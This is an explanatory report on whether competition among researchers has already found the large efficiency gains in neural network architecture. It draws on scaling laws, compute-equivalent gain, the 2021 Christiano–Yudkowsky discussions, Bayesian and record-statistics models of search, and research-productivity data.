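# Has research competition already found the large gains in neural network architecture?

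## What is a neural network architecture, and how is a gain from one measured?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word, by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process of setting them from examples. A network's architecture is the choice of which operations it contains, what order they run in, and which results feed into which. Researchers have proposed new architectures for more than forty years. A few, including the transformer used in today's language models, worked so much better than their predecessors that most of the field moved to them. People disagree about whether another improvement of that size remains to be found. Judging their arguments requires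 a unit for measuring improvement.

Architecture is one of several things that determine how well a network performs. The training data are the examples it learns from. The optimizer is the rule that changes the weights after each batch of examples, and the training recipe covers the run's other settings, such as how big those changes are and how quickly they shrink. Size is the number of parameters. Architecture and size overlap a little. *A Survey of the Usages of Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2018), for example, distinguishes types of network by their number of layers as well as by how their nodes connect. Here, a network with twice as many copies of the same layer counts as a bigger network with the same architecture. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives this choice some experimental support. It found that a language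 model's total size mattered a great deal, while its exact width or depth mattered very little within a wide range.

### Three ways to process an input

Convolutional networks exploit two regularities of images: neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and a feature such as a whisker looks the same wherever it appears. A plain network, which links every pixel to every unit of its first layer, uses neither regularity and needs an enormous number of weights. The textbook chapter *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* gives a figure of a billion weights for a one-megapixel greyscale photograph and a layer of 1,000 units. A convolutional layer instead has a small grid of weights, called the kernel, that slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixels under the kernel by the kernel's weights and adds up the results. In an example from another textbook chapter,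 *Convolutional Neural Networks*, the kernel is 5×5, so each output value depends on one pixel and its neighbours up to two pixels away, and the same 25 weights serve the whole image. Training sets those weights. A network with a stack of such layers can recognize patterns ranging from simple edges to complex structures, according to *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, so it processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory forward. For text, the elements are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2016) describe the standard version in *LSTM*. A cell holds the memory, and gates control what enters, stays and leaves. Each gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token and its own previous output. The forget gate multiplies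 the old contents of the cell, the input gate multiplies the new information, and the two products are added to give the new contents: c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·z(t), where c is the cell, f the forget gate, i the input gate, z the new information and t the position in the sequence. An output gate controls how much of the cell reaches the rest of the network. A forget gate that stays near 1 preserves information over many steps. LSTMs are slow to train on long sequences because each step must wait for the previous one to finish.

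*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which has no recurrence. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, since nothing else in the design carries word order. An attention layer then computes three vectors for every position, called the query, the key and the value. For each position, the layer compares the query with the keys at all positions, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A small feed-forward network transforms the result at each position separately, and the whole block repeats. When the task is to predict the next token, a mask blocks information from later positions. During training, a layer can process all positions at the same time. Information passes between any two positions in a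 single step, whereas a recurrent network needs more steps as the distance grows. But the computation in an attention layer grows with the square of the sequence length, while in a recurrent layer it grows in proportion to the length.

### Loss, compute and the scaling law

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and its loss measures how bad those predictions are. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that the standard loss is cross-entropy. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over text the model did not see in training. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and a model that typically gave the right token a probability of 15% would have a loss of about 1.9.

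Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as multiplications). For a transformer with N parameters trained on D tokens of text, a common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) credits to Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). Training a model with 2.9 billion parameters on 58 billion tokens therefore takes about 10^21 FLOP.

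Loss falls with compute in a regular way. Kaplan and colleagues found that it follows a power law in model size, in data and in compute, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Later researchers added a constant to the formula because it fitted better, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts. The result is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

where

- L(C) is the lowest loss that a given architecture and recipe can reach with C FLOP of training compute;
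- E is the irreducible loss, a floor that remains because text is partly unpredictable even for an ideal model;
- A is a coefficient that sets how high above the floor the curve lies;
- a is the scaling exponent, which sets how quickly the loss approaches the floor as compute grows.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted this formula to small transformers and LSTMs that they trained on the same web text. With E at 1.9, they got A = 86.2 and a = 0.093 for a modern transformer. The formula then gives a loss of about 4.7 at 10^16 FLOP and about 4.2 at 10^17, so ten times the compute removes about 19% of the distance to the floor. Their LSTM had an exponent of 0.067, so the same increase removes only about 14%. Because this difference compounds, halving the distance to the floor takes roughly 1,700 times as much compute with the transformer's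 exponent and roughly 31,000 times as much with the LSTM's.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the distance to the floor plotted against compute is a straight line with slope −a. The law is a summary of measurements, so it doesn't guarantee that the line stays straight outside the range where people have trained models. Why cross-entropy falls as a power law is still an open question according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, and Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may describe behaviour without fully explaining what causes it.

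### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose that an old architecture reaches a certain loss with 10^22 FLOP, and a new one reaches the same loss with 10^21 FLOP. The new architecture's compute-equivalent gain is 10^22 / 10^21 = 10, because the old one needs ten times as much compute to reach the same loss.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, propose measuring the performance of the old and new methods at the same compute C, then estimating the compute C′ at which the old method would match the new one. The gain is C′/C. They devised this procedure to compare improvements applied after training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, but it works equally well for an architecture. They caution that the gain is relative to a family of models, because each family has its own relation between compute and performance.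 They also caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, since extra compute tends to help across many tasks.

The difference in loss is a poor guide to how much an improvement is worth. In the fitted transformer curve above, a tenfold gain at 10^16 FLOP lowers the loss from 4.7 to 4.2, which a reader could easily mistake for a minor refinement.

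A compute-equivalent gain measures the architecture only if everything else is equal and each architecture is trained with its own best recipe. Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM with the dropout settings that earlier work recommended (dropout switches off random parts of the network during training) and got a loss of 6.5. Without dropout, the same LSTM reached 5.9. If they had kept the recommended settings, they would have credited the transformer with a gain that came from the training recipe. They concede that LSTMs might improve further with thorough tuning at every scale.

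FLOP counts also leave out speed. The FlashAttention method runs attention faster and with less energy on the same chips, but it doesn't change the number of operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1 even though it makes training cheaper.

### Constant and scale-dependent gains

A gain can be constant or scale-dependent. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, explains the difference with two lines on a graph of capability against training compute. If a new method shifts the line sideways without changing its slope, the gain is constant, so it is the same factor for a student with one graphics card as for a company with a data centre. If the slope changes, the gain is scale-dependent, because the gap between the lines depends on where one measures it.

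In this formula, when two architectures have the same E and the same a, the compute-equivalent gain is (A_old/A_new)^(1/a), which does not depend on C. With an exponent of 0.093, a new design that lowers A by 19% has a gain of 10 at every scale. When the exponents differ, the gain depends on C, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C) such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C.

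For example, their transformer's gain over their LSTM was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4, which takes far more compute to reach. Their fitted exponents imply that the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Their largest model had only about 29 million parameters, so any figure for a modern budget is an extrapolation of their two fitted lines.

Scale-dependence complicates any search for better designs, because most researchers test new ideas on small models. Researchers who ran only small tests would reject an architecture that performs worse than the standard one at small scale but better at large scale, a possibility that Gundlach and colleagues point out.

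### Gains in data

An architecture can also improve by needing less data, which is different from needing less compute. A network that reaches a given loss with a tenth of the training text, but performs ten times as many operations on each token, has a data gain of 10 and a compute-equivalent gain of 1. If a network instead halves the operations per token and learns the same amount from each token, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 and no data gain.

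Developers can partly trade compute for data within a single architecture. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need significantly less data to reach a given performance. But larger models also use more compute per token. So evidence that a learner needs very little data, which people often cite about the human brain, does not by itself show how much compute that learner saves.

### What counts as a large gain

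Researchers have no agreed definition of a "large" gain. In this report, it means either a compute-equivalent gain of 10 or more from one new design, or an advance that delivers several years of earlier progress at once. A series of small improvements that multiply to 10 over a few years does not count.

How the two halves of that threshold compare depends on the rate of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling fell by a factor of about 2.1 a year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals about three years of progress. At the rate of 2.83 a year that they cite from Ho and colleagues (2024), it equals a little over two. The Epoch AI essay puts the current rate at around 10 a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, which would make a tenfold gain equal to one year of progress. All these rates include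 much besides architecture, and the last one includes better data and the further training that follows the main run. A tenfold gain from architecture alone would therefore represent more years of architectural progress than these figures suggest.

The threshold must also specify a scale and a baseline architecture. By the measurements above, the transformer's gain over the LSTM is below 10 at a loss of 5.3 and well above 10 at 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that share one design and differ only in how much compute goes into them. The series gains about 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary transformers. To say that a large gain remains undiscovered is to say that some unknown design would greatly outperform today's best designs, well tuned, at the scale where people use them.

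## What does the argument claim, and who makes it?

The argument that no such design remains starts from the number of people who have already looked for one. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Better architectures are valuable, because they let a developer reach the same performance with less compute.
2. Value draws searchers, so the more an improvement is worth, the more people look for it.
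3. Searchers find the easy improvements first.
4. Therefore, any improvement that remains is either small or takes a lot of work.

Suppose one person-year of research typically makes models 10% more efficient. Twenty-four such gains compound to about a tenfold gain, so ordinary research would take about 24 person-years to achieve one. If researchers could see how to get the same gain from a single new design in five person-years, someone would already have done it, because it would take much less work. So any tenfold gain that remains should take at least 24 person-years.

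This reasoning assumes that researchers can recognize a good project before they start it. A design that nobody has thought of, or that looks unpromising on paper, could remain undiscovered even if it would take few resources to build. Much of the dispute over the argument is about how often that happens.

People often run together three conclusions:

- No large gain exists.
- Nobody will find a large gain soon.
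- No small group will find a large gain with little work.

The premises most strongly support the conclusion about small groups. They don't show that no large gain exists, because step 4 allows for a large gain that takes a lot of work. Whether anyone will find one soon depends on how much work it needs and how quickly the field does that work. A gain that takes 10,000 person-years is out of reach for a team of ten, but 5,000 researchers working towards it could get there in two years. The large number of researchers in premise 2 therefore leaves few easy gains to find, but also shortens the time needed to reach harder ones.

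### The case from large industries

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a version of this argument in September 2021, during a series of written discussions with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and several others. They were discussing how AI would reach and pass human ability, so Christiano had in mind every kind of improvement to AI, not just architectures.

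The Wright brothers are an obvious counterexample, since two people with a small workshop beat everyone else to powered flight. Christiano answered that the first aeroplane had to become much better before it was important, and that an industry grew up as it improved. He thought this was closely connected to why so few people had been working on flight. In a neglected area, a pair of outsiders can find something that everyone else has missed. But he argued that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that doing much better will be hard. He called this an extremely strong regularity for big industries, and gave machine learning and semiconductors as examples.

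He based this on two beliefs. One is that technology generally takes a lot of work, which he considered a strong empirical fact. The other is that bigger returns generally attract more people, which he considered a slightly weaker fact about sociology. He said that either belief can support the conclusion if the other fails. If nearly everything valuable takes a lot of work, a quick find is unlikely even where few people have looked. If some valuable things are quick to find, people chasing the returns have probably found them already.

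Christiano's conclusion is about small groups. He expected powerful AI to come from a giant industry rather than from a single innovation, and he became more confident of this as the field grew. He also expected machine learning to progress with fewer sudden jumps, and said he might change his mind if it didn't. None of this rules out a much better architecture that thousands of people develop over several years.

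AI Impacts, a project that researches the history and future of AI, reaches a similar view from the history of technology. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* responds to what it calls the "one algorithm" argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people.) Some people suspect that intelligence is conceptually simple, because evolution discovered it relatively quickly and because the mental moves needed to play the board game Go might be nearly all that a large class of intellectual tasks requires. They argue that something simple takes few steps to discover, perhaps only one, and that if it is also valuable, each step should bring enormous progress.

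This argument's forecast depends on whether researchers already have the algorithm. If they don't, finding it should cause a discontinuity, a jump equal to many years of earlier progress. If deep learning is already the algorithm, the remaining work is mostly getting enough hardware, and there may be no great design left to find.

AI Impacts replies that society has invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. So even if simple inventions are unusually likely to cause them, any one simple invention still has a low chance of doing so. Someone who claims that intelligence is simple in a way no earlier invention was would need a stronger reason to believe it. AI Impacts knew of no such reason and rated the argument weak. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is a particularly simple innovation, and if very simple innovations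 often caused discontinuities.

This reply makes a sudden, large gain from one simple insight seem less likely, but it has little bearing on a large gain that arrives in stages.

### Objections about unknown facts

Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work. But he argued that Christiano's conclusion doesn't follow unless Christiano also shows that the work would cost something like $100 billion, that several parties would invest $10 billion first, and that $10 billion would already buy much of the benefit because there are no large thresholds on the way. Otherwise, "a lot of work" might mean the work of 20 or 200 people.

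Yudkowsky added that groups of core researchers often don't scale well past about 50 people. If he is right, the size of a field is a poor measure of how thoroughly its researchers have searched. Ten thousand researchers might give a hard idea no more useful attention than a few dozen would, and most of them might be working on something else.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, criticised the comparison with an efficient market. In such a market, prices reflect what people know, so bargains are hard to find. But he argued that even in a perfectly efficient market, an undiscovered fact about the physical world can still surprise people. Something can be easy to build even though the quickest way to build it is hard to discover. He gave the example of the atomic bomb, which took rare materials, many scientists and a huge building programme because of how nuclear physics works. If the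 physics had been different, someone might have built the bomb alone, much as the mathematician Andrew Wiles spent seven years working in secret on Fermat's Last Theorem.

Bensinger objected to the confidence that people drew from the market argument. He said he wouldn't be confused by someone who gave Yudkowsky's picture of sudden progress a 25% chance, but he would be confused by someone who gave it about 5% on the grounds that machine learning is a fairly efficient field. He thought a detailed understanding of how to build AGI might justify that much confidence, but the efficiency of the field could not.

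Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that a regularity can be evidence before anyone knows its cause. Suppose that in a great many fields, people very rarely discover a new fact that has a large and immediate impact. One could conclude that the fields have nothing in common, so their records are not evidence about AI. One could also conclude that some unknown cause makes such discoveries rare everywhere, which Shah thought was reasonable to believe.

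Shah illustrated the point with a stranger named Alice. Someone who knows only that Alice lives in the United States should give less than a 10% chance that she has a fake skeleton hidden in her home, because most people don't. If they learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween, they should raise that estimate a lot. Shah started with a chance of about 5% for an extreme jump in AI, and saw nothing specific to AI that should move him far from it. He later commented that the heavy investment in AI made a jump less likely, since more effort means people have already found more of the secrets.

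Bensinger answered that general frequencies stop mattering once someone has specific knowledge, just as a customer in a bookshop shouldn't worry that most shops don't sell books. Shah largely accepted this, and the disagreement narrowed to whether AGI depends on something as new to AI as nuclear physics was to bomb-makers. Shah guessed that it doesn't. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the wider split similarly. He said Christiano thought researchers already had basically all the fundamental insights they needed, while Yudkowsky thought large ones were still missing.

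How much the argument can show about architectures depends on the same question. If the best remaining designs are new arrangements of known parts, thousands of researchers have already been searching among designs of that kind, and their failure to find a large gain is strong evidence that there is none to find. If the best design depends on a principle that nobody has thought of, most of that work did not test it.

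Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, raised a problem for Bensinger's side. Many start-ups claim to be about to revolutionize an industry, and many of their stories are plausible and depend on uncertain facts. Karnofsky asked why, if unknown facts are enough to give a sudden leap in AI more than a 5% chance, all those start-ups shouldn't get more than 5% as well. He suggested checking the record of Peter Thiel, an investor who argues that valuable secrets remain for people to find. Thiel had made a lot of money overall, but Karnofsky didn't think that any of Thiel's start-ups with grand plans for physical products had come close to achieving them. This is weak evidence because it was an impression rather than a count. But someone could test a general belief in undiscovered secrets in a similar way, by checking how often people who bet on them turn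 out to be right.

### Byrnes and unsolved mathematics

In 2025, the argument came up again as an objection to the view of Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects a more brain-like kind of AI to overtake today's language models. As Byrnes roughly put it, the objection is that if a very different and much more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it by now. He described this as a typical Christiano argument, but it is stronger than what Christiano said in 2021. Christiano held that a large improvement would take a lot of work, so one could still exist. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that a better version of the objection is that a weaker form of any new kind of AI would come first.

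Byrnes conceded that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier are rather rare in very profitable technologies. But he compared the search for better AI to the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Anyone who proves it will receive $1 million and lasting fame, but Byrnes said it was still unproved simply because proving it is hard.

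Byrnes considered two replies. The first was that mathematicians would have solved the problem if companies had spent billions of dollars on it, as they have on AI. He said that this might be true but doesn't have to be. The second was that a proof so hard to find must be extraordinarily complicated. He disagreed, because many proofs that took a great deal of work to discover look elegant in hindsight. He gave a second example from statistics, where researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

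These comparisons are a good answer to the argument that a simple design would already have been found. A long search shows that the answer is hard to find, but even a simple answer can be hard to find. The comparisons give much less support to the view that a discovery will come soon, since mathematicians have been working on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years.

Architecture research also gives more feedback than a search for a proof. Researchers can measure the loss of a half-successful design and try to improve it, whereas a proof with a serious gap may be worth nothing. A long failure to find a better architecture is therefore somewhat more informative than a long failure to find a proof. Byrnes put more weight on a different argument, that the human cortex proves that important learning methods remain undiscovered.

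### Li Deng's claim in 2015

Well before these discussions, people were saying that the easy gains were gone. On 7 July 2015, the technology news site The Next Platform reported that Li Deng, a research manager at Microsoft, thought the low-hanging fruit in deep learning had been picked. The reporter also wrote that progress would be isolated and incremental for the next couple of years, but this was a summary rather than a quotation.

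Deng's own claim was narrower. He told The Next Platform that speech recognition had no easy gains left. Three or four years earlier, he said, a researcher could get a huge improvement from one graphics card, a lot of data and a little innovation in training, but papers at recent conferences brought little gain. He said most of the easy gains in image recognition were gone too, because the error rate had fallen to 4.7%, close to human performance. He still saw easy gains in analyzing business data.

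Deng repeated these judgements in a tutorial at a speech conference on 6 September 2015. In his slides, *Deep Learning for Speech/Language Processing* (Deng, 2015), he wrote that researchers had taken all of the low-hanging fruit in speech and most of it in images. There didn't seem to be much in natural language, so he thought progress there would take even more innovation and hard work. But he expected that innovation to come, and thought that for language, reasoning and similar tasks it would probably involve new architectures and new ways of learning from indirect signals.

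Deng's claim was therefore about effort. He told The Next Platform that he wanted to encourage serious researchers and PhD students to enter the field, but that start-ups should stay away unless they had a good application for the technology. That advice makes sense if large gains exist but take a lot of work.

The broader forecast in the news report did not hold up well. By the end of 2015, a different team at Microsoft had won the main image-recognition competition with the residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. This makes it possible to train much deeper networks. Jian Sun, a member of the team, said in TechRadar's *How Microsoft beat Google at understanding images with machine learning* that the technique "opens the door to explore network designs". The idea is simple, and it came in a field where Deng thought most of the easy gains had already been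 made. It is less clear whether the gain was large by the tenfold threshold, since researchers at the time usually compared accuracy rather than compute.

The transformer followed in June 2017, which fits what Deng told the conference about language and contradicts the reporter's summary.

In speech, the record is closer to what Deng described. Slides for a plenary talk by Deng (2016) describe a network that got between 3.7% and 5.7% of characters wrong, compared with 4% to 9.7% for people. It combined familiar convolutional and recurrent layers, and took a great deal of engineering and 12,000 hours of training speech. Even so, in a talk that December, *Seven Years of Deep Speech Recognition Revolution*, Deng (2016) listed five areas where breakthroughs in speech recognition might come, the first of which included new specialized architectures.

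Speech recognition also shows that a long period without progress can be poor evidence that no large improvement exists. According to the 2015 slides, the research community had made no improvement for more than ten years before Deng and his colleagues introduced deep networks, which cut the error rate from about 23% to under 13%. Architecture can't account for all of the improvement, however, because Deng lists larger datasets and more powerful graphics processors among the causes of deep learning's success.

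## What does a long search without a find show?

A failed search is evidence, though not proof, that there is nothing to find. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a large gain if one existed.

Suppose that someone starts with a 50% chance that a large undiscovered gain exists, and thinks the search so far had a 90% chance of finding it. (These numbers, and all others in this section without a named source, are illustrative.) Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the revised estimate. In 100 situations like this one:

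- A gain exists in 50. The search finds it in 45 and misses it in 5.
- No gain exists in the other 50, so the search finds nothing in all of them.

The search therefore finds nothing in 55 situations, and a gain exists in 5 of those. The chance that a gain exists has fallen from 50% to 5/55, or 9%.

If the search had only a 30% chance of finding the gain, it finds 15 of the 50 and misses 35. It then finds nothing in 85 situations, and a gain exists in 35 of them, which is 41%. In general, the revised probability is

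p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

where p is the starting probability and d is the chance that the search would have found the gain. Two people can agree that thousands of researchers have looked, and still disagree about what remains, because they disagree about d.

The value of d may also differ between new arrangements of known parts and designs that depend on an unknown principle. Suppose a large gain, if it exists, is equally likely to be of either kind, and the search had a 90% chance of finding a new arrangement but no chance of finding a new principle. After the search fails, there is a 3% chance that a gain from known parts remains and a 32% chance that a gain from a new principle remains.

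### Records and tails

This calculation treats a large gain as a single hidden object. Another approach treats each new architecture as a random draw from a fixed distribution of efficiency, where most draws are poor and a few are very good. The question is then how often a new draw beats the best so far, and by how much.

If researchers have tried n designs and then try n more, the best of all 2n is equally likely to be in either batch, so the second batch has a 50% chance of setting a new record. This holds for independent draws from any continuous distribution. The chance that the very next design sets a record is about 1/n (Jones 2022, *Recipes and Economic Growth*). After 10,000 designs, the next one therefore has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the best yet, but the next 10,000 together still have a 50% chance of including a new best.

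The size of the new record depends on the distribution's upper tail, which describes how quickly designs become rarer as they become more efficient. In a heavy tail with exponent k, designs that are c times as efficient are c^k times as rare. A design ten times as efficient is ten times as rare if k is 1 and a hundred times as rare if k is 2.

In that case, the chance that the second batch's best design is at least c times as efficient as the first batch's best is about 1/(1 + c^k). Multiplying the efficiency of every design in the first batch by c would make the top of that batch look like the top of a batch c^k times as large. The n new designs would then be compared with the equivalent of n·c^k old ones, so the chance that the best design overall is a new one is n/(n + n·c^k).

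| Tail exponent k | Chance that doubling the search at least doubles the best efficiency | Chance that it raises the best efficiency at least tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 24% |
| 1 | 33% | 9% |
| 2 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.1% |

These chances include cases where several records in a row together produce the rise. The chance that a single design beats the previous record tenfold is a little lower, about 7% for k = 1 and 0.7% for k = 2.

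In a thin tail, designs become rare much faster as they get better. Jones shows that for the exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the best of K draws grows only with the logarithm of K. The best of 10,000 designs would typically be about 9.6 times as efficient as the average design. Another 10,000 would typically raise this to about 10.3, and a tenfold jump would be practically impossible.

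A distribution can also have an upper limit. If efficiency were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 10,000 designs would score about 99.99. Doubling the search would still have a 50% chance of setting a record, but the new record could be at most about 0.01 higher.

In these terms, insights are "lumpy" (a few matter far more than the rest) when the tail is heavy and k is small. Someone who says that progress comes from many small improvements is claiming that k is large or that the tail is thin.

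Whether any design stands out depends on whether designs are compared by loss or by compute. On the transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, k = 1 means that designs become ten times rarer with each further 19% cut in the gap between the loss and its floor. No design would have a far better loss than the others, even though the same designs have a heavy tail when measured in compute.

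A series of small records is only weak evidence about k, because heavy tails also produce long periods without a large gain. Suppose someone thinks k = 1 and k = 2 are equally likely, then sees the search double three times without a tenfold rise. Their probability that k = 1 falls only from 50% to 44%. After ten such doublings, which make the search about a thousand times larger, it is still 30%.

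### The growth of the search

The chance of a record depends on how much the search grows relative to its past, so the field's growth rate matters. The fact sheet for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2025) lists 1,354 attendees in 2010 and about 26,400 registrations in 2025, a doubling about every three and a half years. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions to the main programme rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, doubling in a little over four years.

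Other counts show faster growth. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) found that the number of AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) had grown roughly tenfold every six years, or doubled every 22 months. An unofficial tally in *Record-Breaking Submissions* (2025), by the forum user root, shows submissions to another conference, ICLR, rising fourfold between the 2023 and 2026 meetings.

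None of these figures is for architecture research alone. Many of the papers are about other subjects, and researchers often resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. A doubling time of four years is a reasonable round number for illustration.

If yearly research has doubled every four years for a long time, half of all the research ever done took place in the last four years, and three quarters in the last eight. People have worked on neural networks for decades, but most of the search is recent. If the growth continues, the next four years will bring as much research as all previous years combined.

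The number of years without a large gain is therefore a poor guide to future gains. Over twelve years at this rate, researchers would try seven new designs for every one already tried. When new designs outnumber old ones by r to 1, the chance that the best efficiency rises at least c-fold is r/(r + c^k). The chance of at least a tenfold rise over those twelve years is then 41% if k = 1 and 7% if k = 2.

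This growth can't continue forever. If the amount of research done each year stayed at today's level, the cumulative total would take nearly six years to double and nearly twelve more to double again. Large gains would then become less frequent even if the distribution of designs stayed the same.

*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) tests the idea of repeated draws against real records. If researchers draw designs at a constant rate, each wait for a new record should be about 2.7 times as long as the last, because each record is harder to beat. But across 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks (standard tests of performance), the waits were roughly constant or lengthened slowly.

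If search grew exponentially, the waits between records would be roughly constant, so the model might still hold if effort has been growing. Erdil and Sevilla object that this makes the model too flexible, because anyone free to choose both the tail and the rate of search can fit it to any series of records. The calculations above therefore show only what follows from an assumed tail and an assumed amount of searching, not that architecture research works this way.

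Erdil and Sevilla instead fitted a model that predicts the size of each improvement from the number of earlier records. In this model, doubling the number of records on a benchmark cuts the typical improvement by roughly a third, but about one improvement in 50 should still be ten times as large as recent ones. Such an improvement is not the same as a tenfold compute-equivalent gain, because they measured improvements by error rates, and bigger models and more data contributed to them. The evidence for any single benchmark is also thin, since none had more than 14 record results. Still, it suggests that improvements far above the recent trend are uncommon but not extremely rare.

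### Searchers who look in the same places

The number of researchers is a good measure of how thorough the search is only if they look in different places. Suppose 1,000 teams each have a 0.1% chance of finding a large gain that exists. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Now suppose the teams form 50 groups, and everyone in a group tries almost the same thing. The chance that anyone succeeds is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%.

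The effective number of searchers has fallen from 1,000 to 50. With the same starting probability of 50%, the earlier formula lowers the chance that a gain exists to 27% if 1,000 independent teams fail, but only to 49% if the 50 groups fail.

Repeated work has some value, because a good design may fail the first time if a team chose poor training settings, and another team may get it to work. But once several competent teams have tested an idea properly, another test adds very little. AI researchers share hardware, software and benchmarks, so they probably explore far fewer ideas than the same number of independent researchers would.

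Correlation doesn't necessarily change the record calculation. If the share of duplicated work stays the same as the field grows, twice as many researchers still try twice as many different designs, so the chance of a record is still 50%. But if newcomers mostly work in already popular areas, the number of different designs grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

### Ideas as draws in economics

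Economists have used the same picture to explain long-run growth. In Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, each idea is a draw from a distribution, and the economy uses the best one so far. Productivity grows at a steady percentage rate only if research expands exponentially and the distribution has a heavy tail. Its growth rate is then the growth rate of the total number of draws divided by k, the tail exponent.

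Jones shows that steady exponential growth doesn't require a heavy tail if ideas are combinations of existing parts. If each idea is a recipe that includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number. If N grows exponentially and researchers evaluate all the recipes, the number of draws grows fast enough to produce steady exponential growth even with a thin tail.

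In Kortum's model, the number of successful ideas per year stays constant even as the number of researchers grows, because each idea brings a large gain. In the version with combinations and thin tails, each successful idea brings a small gain, so steady growth requires more of them each year. Jones reports that yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially, which supports the version with combinations. Many small gains can also produce rapid progress, so rapid progress in a field is not good evidence that single large gains are common there.

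Neural networks are also combinations of parts, but testing each combination takes a training run. Thirty optional components allow about a billion designs, and researchers can train only a tiny fraction of them. Most of the untested designs may be useless. Jones recounts that the economist George Akerlof raised a similar doubt when Paul Romer presented calculations like these at a seminar.

### Research productivity

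The best-known evidence that ideas become harder to find as people search comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (working paper 2017, journal article 2020). They divided the rate of progress in several fields by the amount of research behind it. In semiconductors, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 35% growth a year. They measured research by dividing the spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers. This effective number of researchers rose 18-fold while the rate of progress stayed the same, so progress per researcher fell by about 6.8% a year.

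The size of the fall in research productivity depends on whose spending is counted. The narrowest measure of industry research gives a factor of 8, and counting only Intel gives about 350. Bloom and colleagues warn that the result would be misleading if they had missed a lot of research in the early years. But every version shows a large fall, and they also found that research productivity fell for crop yields and medicine.

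These results support the premise that searchers find the easy improvements first. Chips kept improving at the same rate for more than 40 years, so the results don't show that chip designers ran out of improvements. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because research effort grew so fast. If so, fast growth in research effort could have the same effect in machine learning.

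They also allowed for duplicated work. If the output of ideas is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 3/4, doubling the researchers yields only 68% more ideas. This adjustment makes the measured fall in productivity smaller but doesn't remove it.

The semiconductor figures also give reason to distrust the model of independent draws. Research effort took about ten years to double, and in that time transistor counts rose more than thirtyfold. Independent draws would produce that much progress only if k were about 0.2, and the progress would then have come in enormous leaps roughly 15 years apart. Actual progress was steady, because chip designers built each generation on the one before instead of drawing afresh from a fixed distribution. If architecture researchers do the same, they can make steady progress without any single large gain.

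One objection to Bloom and colleagues is that they measure progress by percentage growth rather than absolute gains. Suppose a constant number of researchers adds the same amount to crop yields every year. The growth rate falls as yields rise, so by the standard of Bloom and colleagues, ideas have become harder to find. Others disagree, according to an essay published by the OECD, because constant effort is still producing constant absolute gains. For architectures, a percentage measure makes more sense, since a compute-equivalent gain of 2 halves the compute needed whatever the starting point.

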